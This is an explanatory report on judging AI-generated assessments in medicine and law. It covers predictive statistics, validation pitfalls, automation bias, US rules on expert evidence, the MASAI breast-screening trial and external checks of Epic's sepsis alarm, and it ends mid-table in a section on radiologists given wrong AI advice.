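# Evaluating the reliability of AI-generated assessments in high-stakes decisions

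## What it means for an AI assessment to be reliable

An AI-generated assessment is a conclusion about a person, an event or a system that an AI system produces wholly or in part. It can be a diagnosis, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, a match between two faces, or a finding that a safety valve will hold. Doctors, judges, insurers and safety regulators now routinely receive such conclusions and have to decide how much to trust them. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, cites a survey in which more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool in their judicial work.

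Suppose software for reading chest scans flags a shadow on a patient's lung as probable cancer. Her doctor can order a biopsy, which means a needle through the chest wall and some risk of a collapsed lung, or ask her to return for another scan in three months. The vendor advertises the software as 90% accurate.

Three separate questions bear on the doctor's choice: how often the software is right across many patients, whether it is right about this patient, and whether the doctor gives the flag the weight it deserves. Accurate software still makes mistakes about particular people, and a doctor can follow a bad flag or dismiss a good one. A study of thousands of scans can establish how accurate the software is in general, but only the biopsy or the passage of time will show whether this patient has cancer. Neither kind of evidence shows how doctors respond to flags.

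Baker and Hobart (2025) suggest that a judge ask whether the developers designed the model for the proposed use, and whether the person deciding the facts understands the model's limits. Their *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* is a new chapter in the reference manual on science that the Federal Judicial Center distributes to US federal judges.

### From a flag to a probability

"90% accurate" can mean several things. Ground truth is the fact that people later check an assessment against, in this case the pathologist's finding. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag. Suppose the lung software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

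When an AI flags a patient, the doctor needs to know how likely it is that the patient has the condition. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Sensitivity and specificity don't provide it on their own, because they are measured in patients whose condition is already known. The positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the group under assessment.

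The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is how many times more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The software flags 90% of people with cancer and 10% of people without it, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is simple in odds form:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

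In a routine screening programme where 1% of people have lung cancer, the odds before the scan are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies the odds by 9, giving 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, so about 8% of flagged people (one in twelve) have cancer. In a clinic for patients with worrying symptoms, where 20% have lung cancer, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 9 to 4, so about 69% of flagged people (nine in thirteen) have cancer.

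| Per 10,000 people scanned | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 100 | 2,000 |
| True flags | 90 | 1,800 |
| False flags | 990 | 800 |
| Share of flags that are true | 8% | 69% |

The same calculation applies when there is no flag. The likelihood ratio is then 10/90, or one ninth. An unflagged person in the screening programme has roughly a 0.1% chance of cancer, while an unflagged patient in the clinic still has a chance of about 2.7%, which might lead a careful doctor to investigate further.

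Overall accuracy, which vendors often quote, can be very misleading when a condition is rare. In the screening programme, software that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99% of people but would miss every cancer.

The base rate is even lower in database searches. Baker and Hobart report that the FBI ran its face recognition algorithm on federal and state databases more than 390,000 times between 2011 and 2019. If a system with a specificity of 99.9% searched a million photographs, one of which showed the suspect, it would wrongly match about a thousand people. The likelihood ratio of a match would be close to 1,000, compared with 9 for the lung software, yet any single match would almost certainly be the wrong person unless other evidence had already narrowed the list of possible suspects.

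Many systems give a probability instead of a flag, and for these calibration matters, meaning that the stated probabilities should match observed frequencies. Among patients assigned a 30% risk of cancer, about 30% should turn out to have it. A system can rank patients perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it assigns 10% to patients whose true rate is 5%, and 40% to patients whose true rate is 20%, it ranks them correctly but doubles their risk. A hospital that orders a biopsy above 30% would then biopsy patients whose true risk is only 20%. Calibration is not sufficient either, because a system that gave every patient the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not help the hospital decide whom to biopsy.

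### Developers' tests and external validation

A figure like the likelihood ratio of 9 usually comes from a test that the developer ran. There are several ordinary reasons why such a test overstates how well a system will do elsewhere, even when the developer acts in good faith.

Measured accuracy depends partly on which patients are tested. A developer working from a cancer centre's files may test on people with large, obvious tumours and on healthy volunteers, while an ordinary clinic sees old scars, healed infections and tumours a few millimetres wide. If sensitivity and specificity both fall to 80% on these harder cases, the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 4, and a flag in the screening programme is right about 4% of the time instead of 8%.

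Leaked outcome data can do more damage. If the inputs include a referral code that clerks enter only after a doctor has begun to suspect cancer, the software can score well by relying on that code, which will not yet be in the record when a prediction would be useful. Leakage also happens when scans of the same patient are in both the training and test data.

Most flags are based on a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. If a developer tries many cut-offs on the test data and reports the best one, that cut-off is fitted to chance features of the sample and will usually do worse on the next sample.

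External validation means testing a system on data from places or people that the developer did not use to build it, preferably with someone else running the test. If the threshold is fixed beforehand, the test gives a fair estimate of how the system performs on a new population. It exposes leakage only if testers limit the system's inputs to what a doctor would have had at the time. If clerks at a second hospital enter the same referral code, a test there will reproduce the first hospital's inflated result. Testers also need ground truth for the people the system did not flag. If only flagged patients get a biopsy, missed cancers are not counted and sensitivity looks better than it is.

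Furman's (2026) *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* includes a similar list in the draft note to a proposed US federal rule on AI evidence. Judges would ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it.

Even a good external validation goes out of date. Vendors change their models, and Williams points to research in which performance drifted within a single named version. Even a good validation study also gives the doctor only a likelihood ratio. To assess a particular patient, she has to combine it with the base rate for similar people and whatever else she knows that the software does not take into account.

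### Automation bias and under-reliance

A doctor who understands all of this can still make two opposite mistakes. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, she might see that a flagged shadow matches a scar on a scan from five years ago, but order a biopsy anyway because of the flag. The other is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct automated advice. After a long run of false alarms, she might ignore a flag on a real tumour. That habit can easily form in a screening programme where eleven in twelve flags are false.

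Williams measures automation bias and under-reliance with a method from human-factors research, which has studied the problem in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. That literature calls good use of a tool appropriate reliance, and measures it by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Automation bias lowers the catch rate, and under-reliance lowers the acceptance rate. A study needs both rates because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but accept no correct output.

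If software gets a yes-or-no decision right in 90 cases out of 100, a doctor who accepts nine in ten of its correct answers and catches half of its wrong ones makes 81 + 5 = 86 right decisions, fewer than if she had accepted every answer. At that catch rate, her review improves on the software only if she accepts more than 94% of its correct answers. If the software is right in only 60 cases out of 100, the same doctor makes 54 + 20 = 74 right decisions, 14 more than the software alone. The value of a human check therefore depends on the tool as much as on the person, and having a doctor review every result is not by itself evidence of safety. Researchers have run experiments to measure how often doctors catch wrong advice.

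Institutions tend to write rules about review because rules are easier to produce than measurements. Williams calls this substituting process for evidence and cites the Mississippi case *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), in which a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to independently verify AI output. A signature certifying review establishes who is responsible, but not what share of errors the review catches.

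### Admissibility, weight and the standard of proof

Courts faced this problem long before AI, with expert witnesses whose reasoning juries could not follow. American law divides it into admissibility and weight. The judge decides admissibility, which is whether evidence can be considered at all. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, decides weight, which is how much the admitted evidence counts in the decision.

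For most of the twentieth century, the usual test for admitting evidence from new scientific techniques came from *Frye v. United States* (1923). In that case, a federal appeals court in Washington excluded the results of a blood-pressure lie detector, a crude forerunner of the polygraph, and held that a technique must have gained general acceptance in its field. Judges need little scientific expertise to apply this test, since they are in effect only determining how many scientists in the field accept the technique.

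Federal courts left it behind with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that their mothers took in pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and no study had found that the drug caused malformations. The families answered with eight experts of their own, who relied on test-tube and animal experiments, on the drug's chemical structure and on reanalyses of the published data. The lower courts refused to hear them because their methods lacked general acceptance. The Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced Frye, and that the trial judge must make sure scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant. It offered some factors as a guide:

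- whether anyone can test the technique, and has
- peer review and publication
- the known or potential rate of error
- standards that control how people carry the technique out
- general acceptance, which survives as one consideration among several

The Court called the inquiry flexible. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, did not think judges should have to become "amateur scientists". The families still lost when the case went back to the appeals court. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), that court found that their experts had offered little more than credentials, conclusions and assurances.

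Two smaller points in the Daubert opinion apply well to AI. First, the Court noted that scientists often use "reliability" to mean consistency, but said that it was using the word to mean trustworthiness. Software that gives the same wrong answer every time is reliable only in the scientists' sense. Second, the Court required "fit" between the science and the question. Astronomy can establish whether a night was dark, but a full moon does not help decide whether someone behaved irrationally unless there are good grounds for a link. Similarly, a validation study of lung software in smokers over sixty is sound evidence about that group, but not about other patients unless there are good grounds for extending the results to them.

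The Court extended the judge's duty in two later cases. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) it upheld a judge who had excluded experts because the gap between their studies and their conclusion was too wide. In one study, infant mice had developed a different cancer from the plaintiff's. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) it applied the same scrutiny to experts who are not scientists, such as a tyre examiner who had devised his own four-factor test and then discounted its results.

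The current text of *Rule 702* (2023), in the U.S. Code, requires the party offering an expert to show the court that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The last two requirements match the distinction between software that is accurate in general and software that is used properly on a particular patient.

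The words "more likely than not" were added to Rule 702 in December 2023. In Daubert the Court had said that cross-examination was the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence", and some judges took this to mean that they should admit shaky testimony and let the jury sort it out. The committee that drafted the amendment said those rulings were wrong. It was also concerned about experts overstating their conclusions. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, recalls that Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic testimony for the President's science advisers, wanted an official note setting standards for such testimony. When Lander learned that notes can only accompany an amendment, he asked whether the committee might "change a comma" so that it could add one. The note to the 2023 amendment says that forensic experts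 should avoid claims of absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and that judges should obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

Not every state followed the federal courts. Aguiar's *An Analysis of the Frye Standard* quotes a 2016 decision in which New York's highest court still applied the general acceptance test.

The bar for admitting expert evidence is fairly low. The committee notes in the U.S. Code describe the exclusion of experts as the exception, and they quote an appeals court to the effect that a party must show that its expert's opinion is reliable, which is a lower bar than showing that it is correct. With published tests and a known error rate, the lung software might well satisfy Rule 702, even though eleven of its twelve flags would be false in a screening programme. A judge who admits its output accepts only that the method is reliable, and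 the jury must still work out how likely a particular flag is to be true.

How sure the jury must then be depends on the standard of proof. Most American civil cases use the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Some civil matters need clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts attach no percentage to these higher standards, but the odds form can illustrate the difference. A result with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability of a claim above 50% only if it was above 10% beforehand. To reach 95%, the probability must have started at about 68%. A flag that is enough to decide a civil case could therefore add little to a weak prosecution.

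### Why generated text is harder to characterise than a score

The discussion so far has assumed outputs that people can count, such as flags, scores and matches. Lawyers already use software that produces such outputs. Technology-assisted review sorts the documents in a lawsuit into relevant and irrelevant. Its users measure recall and precision, which are other names for sensitivity and positive predictive value, and courts have accepted it on that basis for more than a decade. Williams explains that this works because the set of documents is fixed, a human reviewer can check a sample at reasonable cost, and the court wants to know a rate.

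A chatbot's draft of a medical summary, an expert report or a safety analysis is a unique document that can take as long to check thoroughly as to write. The harm may also lie in a single item, since one invented case in a court brief is a different kind of failure from a 5% miss rate in document review. Williams concludes that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents, which seems too strong, because researchers can count errors across many answers from one tool on one kind of task. Williams cites a study published in 2024 in which general-purpose models got 58–82% of case-law questions wrong, and another from 2025 in which 17–33% of answers from commercial legal research tools were wrong or unsupported. Both figures describe old models. Such a rate is also of limited use to the reader of one particular document, because the errors in it may be trivial or fatal and come with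 no score.

Even a low rate of invented citations can create a substantial risk of error in a long document. If each citation in a brief independently has a 1% chance of being invented, a brief with 40 citations has about a 33% chance of containing at least one invented citation.

Risk analysts ask how often a failure happens, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it. Some errors are much easier to catch than others in the same text. Anyone with a legal database can look up a fabricated source, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to check. If a draft leaves out the controlling precedent, or the one fact in a patient's history that rules out a drug, the reviewer can discover this only by repeating the research the tool was supposed to save.

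Automated checkers can help find some citation errors. Williams describes a 2026 benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, who planted errors in legal briefs and had AI systems check the citations. The most sensitive system found 83% of the errors, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct. The systems reliably spotted cases that do not exist, but were much weaker at spotting wrong page references and real cases that do not support the point for which the brief cites them.

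## Breast screening and sepsis alerts: checking AI scores against what happened to patients

A score is easier to check than a generated document, as long as someone eventually learns what happened to the patient. In Sweden, researchers followed more than 100,000 women and found no sign that radiologists missed more cancers when AI helped them read mammograms (breast X-rays). In the United States, hundreds of hospitals switched on a sepsis alarm with little public evidence of how well it worked. Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared the alarm's scores with their own patients' records and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

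### How scores decided who read each mammogram

Sweden's national programme invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every eighteen months to two years, and two radiologists read each one. Double reading is standard in European screening, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, which is more than 2,000 extra readings for each extra cancer. The team, based at Lund University, ran a trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) to see whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

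The trial used Transpara 1.7.0, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. These included more than 10,000 cancers with biopsy results, and some older mammograms with visible tumours that radiologists had missed.

Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. The score is a ranking, not a probability, because the developers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations get each score. A woman with a 10 is in the most suspicious tenth but probably does not have cancer. In earlier studies, 87–90% of the cancers that screening detected were in examinations that scored 10. If the same was true in MASAI, radiologists found cancer in only about 6% of the women with a 10.

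One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, so the software never cleared anyone by itself. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image and scored each one from 1 to 98. The radiologists were told to read the images first and turn on the marks only at the end, a sensible precaution because false suggestions can mislead radiologists. But they could see the overall score from the start, so the protection was only partial. For the top 1% of scores, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

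After the radiographer had taken the X-rays, the hospital's image archive assigned each examination at random to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Neither the women nor the radiographers knew who was in which group. The radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read. The software failed to process 342 examinations in the AI group, which then got ordinary double reading. The researchers still counted these in the AI group, so the comparison reflects how the procedure would work in a clinic, including software failures.

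The trial also had an early safety check, after about 80,000 women had enrolled. Radiologists in the AI group had to be finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. They were finding 6.1, and the trial continued.

### Counting the cancers that screening missed

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, compared screening with AI support to double reading without AI. Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women with AI support and 262 among 52,872 women without it. They recalled more women in the AI group (1,110 against 1,027), but nearly all of the difference was true cancers. In the AI group, 772 recalled women did not have breast cancer, against 765 in the other group.

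These figures leave out missed cancers, since pathologists examined tissue only from women whom radiologists had recalled. Some of the extra cancers detected may also be slow tumours that would never have harmed the patient. Doctors call detecting these overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

To estimate the misses, the researchers counted interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Typically the woman notices a lump and has it investigated, and the cancer registry records her cancer whatever her mammogram score was. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening and have a worse prognosis, so they also matter more to patients than most outcomes a trial could measure.

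The count includes some tumours that grew after the mammogram, so it doesn't measure only errors. In retrospective studies that Lång and colleagues cite, about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier images. Random assignment solves most of this problem because the two groups should have had about the same number of new, fast-growing tumours. Any difference beyond chance therefore comes from how radiologists read the mammograms.

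Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They reported on all but 19 of the 105,934 women randomised. The table combines their figures with the earlier ones.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
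| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading, and the women in that group had slightly fewer interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers, that screening found. It was 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the comparison group. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should contain about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra 76 were not cancers that would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years. Women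 in the comparison group presumably had similar tumours that nobody had yet found. The next mammogram would catch some of them, and others might never have caused trouble.

Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, the kind that screening is meant to catch. There were also 23 more in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. About half of that increase was in the highest grade and none in the lowest. This makes overdiagnosis less likely to be the main explanation, though two years is too short to rule it out.

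### What non-inferiority establishes

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a margin that researchers fix in advance. The MASAI team weighed interval cancers against radiologists' workload and set the margin at 20% more interval cancers with AI than without. They calculated that they needed to enroll 100,000 women for at least an 80% chance of showing that any increase was within this margin.

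The observed ratio was 0.88, or 12% fewer interval cancers per woman in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial succeeded because the upper end of that range was below 1.20. Despite the large number of women, the range is wide because the comparison depends on only 175 interval cancers.

The result makes it unlikely that AI-supported reading leads to many more missed cancers, but it does not establish that it leads to fewer. A true increase of 18% would also fit the data. That would be about 32 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women, alongside about 92,000 fewer readings. Superiority was a secondary hypothesis of the trial, and the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.41, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large).

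Some accounts of the trial claim more than this. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases". In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. An expert panel was more careful in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. It called the reduction nonsignificant but still saw a role for AI-supported reading. The panel's position seems right, because finding more cancers with no more false alarms and far less reading is a good reason to adopt the procedure, if the number of missed cancers is very unlikely to be much higher.

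Radiologists in the trial read all the images at one hospital unit in Malmö, and the images came from one manufacturer's machines. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. Before relying on the result, a clinic in another country with less experienced radiologists would have to ask whether it applies to their circumstances, which the Daubert opinion calls "fit". The trial tested only one procedure, so it also does not support letting the software clear low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist.

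Nobody yet knows whether AI-supported reading reduces deaths from breast cancer, and finding out will take much longer follow-up. Interval cancers are a reasonable stand-in. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says adopting it is fairly easy because it mostly involves connecting the software to existing IT systems.

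### A sepsis alarm inside the patient record

Epic's sepsis alarm was even easier to adopt because it came with software that hospitals already had. Epic's systems hold the electronic records of more than half of US patients. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. About a third of people who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague.

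Epic released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a formula that weighs items in the patient's record and produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic fitted it to data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Each hospital chose the score above which staff would get an alert, and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8.

Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off score for an alert, which makes it useful for comparing models, but a hospital cannot work out from the AUC alone how many alerts will be false.

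In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They compared its scores with whether patients developed sepsis, using 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63.

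Michigan used a cut-off of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. At that level:

- the model generated alerts for 18% of all stays
- sensitivity was 33%, so it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases
- specificity was 83%
- the positive predictive value was 12%, so doctors would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis

An alert therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with 9 for the imaginary lung software. It carried some information, but not much for an alarm that went off for nearly one patient in five.

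Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis, as Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and of Medicare, the federal insurance programme. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. The same group had tested Epic's Deterioration Index, a separate score, and found that it worked as well as the company claimed.

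### Alerts that follow the doctor's own orders

Epic's way of dating sepsis creates a more serious problem, a real case of the leakage that the referral code illustrated earlier. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. The orders go into the patient's record, and because antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, the score rises and an alert appears. Hours later, the patient's organ function worsens enough to meet the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who compares only the times of the alert and the diagnosis will count this as a successful early warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert appeared.

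In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a certain moment, then repeated the calculation with earlier cutoffs.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
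|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order that suggested suspicion of sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same scores for the same patients look excellent, mediocre or useless, depending on when the evaluator stops counting them. In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the base rate, so choosing patients at random would have worked about as well. That row matters most for an early warning, because in 85% of the sepsis cases doctors had already ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

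Any model might do worse early in a stay, when the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues tested this with a simple model of their own, which used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits but ignored doctors' orders. When they moved the stopping point from the sepsis criteria to the first order, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Thin early records therefore seem to explain much of the drop in Epic's model, and reliance on doctors' decisions probably explains most of the rest. The simple model did almost as well as Epic's before the sepsis criteria were met.

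Other hospitals had similar results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 emergency visits in Houston during 2023. Within a six-hour window, the alarm had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

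### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do before they switch the model on. It said their cut-off would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It added that customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

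A higher cut-off would indeed have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases than the two-thirds it already missed, and its AUC would still have been 0.63. As for transparency, customers could read the model's confidential information sheet, but Singh told Contagion (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, 2021) that the developer alone decides what goes into such a sheet.

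Epic's best argument was that the model had flagged 183 patients, 7% of all those with sepsis, whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly. The company said that finding such hard cases is the model's purpose, and that it might have saved these patients. That is a fair way to judge an alarm, since an alert about a patient already on treatment is of little use. But the model produced alerts for 6,971 hospital stays, or 38 for each of the 183 patients. Staff would have had to keep taking the alerts seriously, and under-reliance makes that unlikely.

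### What the second version changed

In 2022 Epic released version 2 of its model, which combines many small decision trees instead of a single weighted formula and can be tuned on each hospital's own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 in its internal tests. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the tuned model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They included emergency visits and hospital stays, and counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's cut-off so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

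| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Version 2's AUC was higher at every site. It also mostly did well on the test that version 1 failed. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning ahead of the doctors ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

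The variation between sites is a good reason for each hospital to test the software on its own patients (local validation). With these cut-offs, a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert in Ann Arbor but not at the other three sites. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the best AUC, but four out of five alerts there were still false because sepsis was rare. To get a warning within 12 hours of sepsis, staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true case.

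Two features of the study probably make the model look more accurate than it is. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count has not come back, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts were also live during data collection. Under the study's definition, Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics. A doctor who sees an alert may order both, and the patient may then count as a case that the model predicted. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which is somewhat reassuring.

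Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem of live alerts by studying three hospitals around Boston where clinicians could not see version 2's scores. The usual method, which counts each hospital stay once, gave an AUC of 0.86 across 31,951 stays. When they instead checked every hour whether patients developed sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

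This happens because the usual method keeps only one score per patient. For a patient who develops sepsis on the fifth day, it takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and discards any false alarms from the first four days. For a patient without sepsis, it takes the highest score from the whole stay, but half of these patients went home within five hours, so there was little time for a false alarm. Nurses and doctors get alerts hour by hour, so the hourly figures are closer to what they experience.

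Hospitals often mute alerts for a few hours after one goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC dropped to 0.53, apparently because an early false alarm could silence a later true one.

The Boston hospitals had not tuned the model, which probably explains part of the gap between their results and those at the four tuned sites, where the AUC for individual scores with a 12-hour window was between 0.75 and 0.85. The methods also differ, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results. A hospital that reads only "0.86" on an information sheet cannot tell which kind of figure it is.

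As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study.

### What each check costs

MASAI took almost five years. The first woman joined in April 2021 and the last in December 2022. The team then had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear, and allowed another six months for the cancer registry to record them. The main results came out in January 2026. The trial took less work than it might seem, because the women were coming for mammograms anyway and were randomised through the image archive. Radiologists did about 48,000 fewer readings for the AI group than for the comparison group. The main drawback was the time the trial took. The results apply to a version of the software from 2021 or earlier, and nobody could repeat such a trial for every update.

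Checking an alarm against existing records is much faster. Epic's model had already calculated a score for every patient, so the Michigan researchers "only had to pull the data", as the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) puts it. The 2026 study's analysis of 227,091 encounters took four weeks, using data the sites had collected over two to seventeen months. The Boston hospitals' silent run lasted two and a half months and put no patient at risk. Skilled people still have to decide what counts as sepsis, reconstruct when each order went in, and check that the data were extracted correctly, which analysts and engineers at Michigan did by hand. Each hospital also has to repeat the work after an update or when its mix of patients changes.

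Records can show whether the scores were right and early, but not whether they helped patients. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study did not measure the effect on deaths. Kamran and colleagues cite one group that found patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used version 1. Only a comparison between patients with and without the alerts can show whether the alerts help, and for sepsis this could be done quickly. In the Boston study, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, so a trial that switched the alerts on for a random half of patients could record time to antibiotics within days of each admission and deaths within about a month.

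## Doctors given wrong advice by AI

Hospital records seldom show whether doctors follow AI advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, because the records do not include what the doctor would have decided alone. Researchers therefore run experiments that give clinicians advice with known errors, often planted deliberately, and count how many the clinicians catch.

### Radiologists with a sham AI

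Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists time to start trusting the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

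| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
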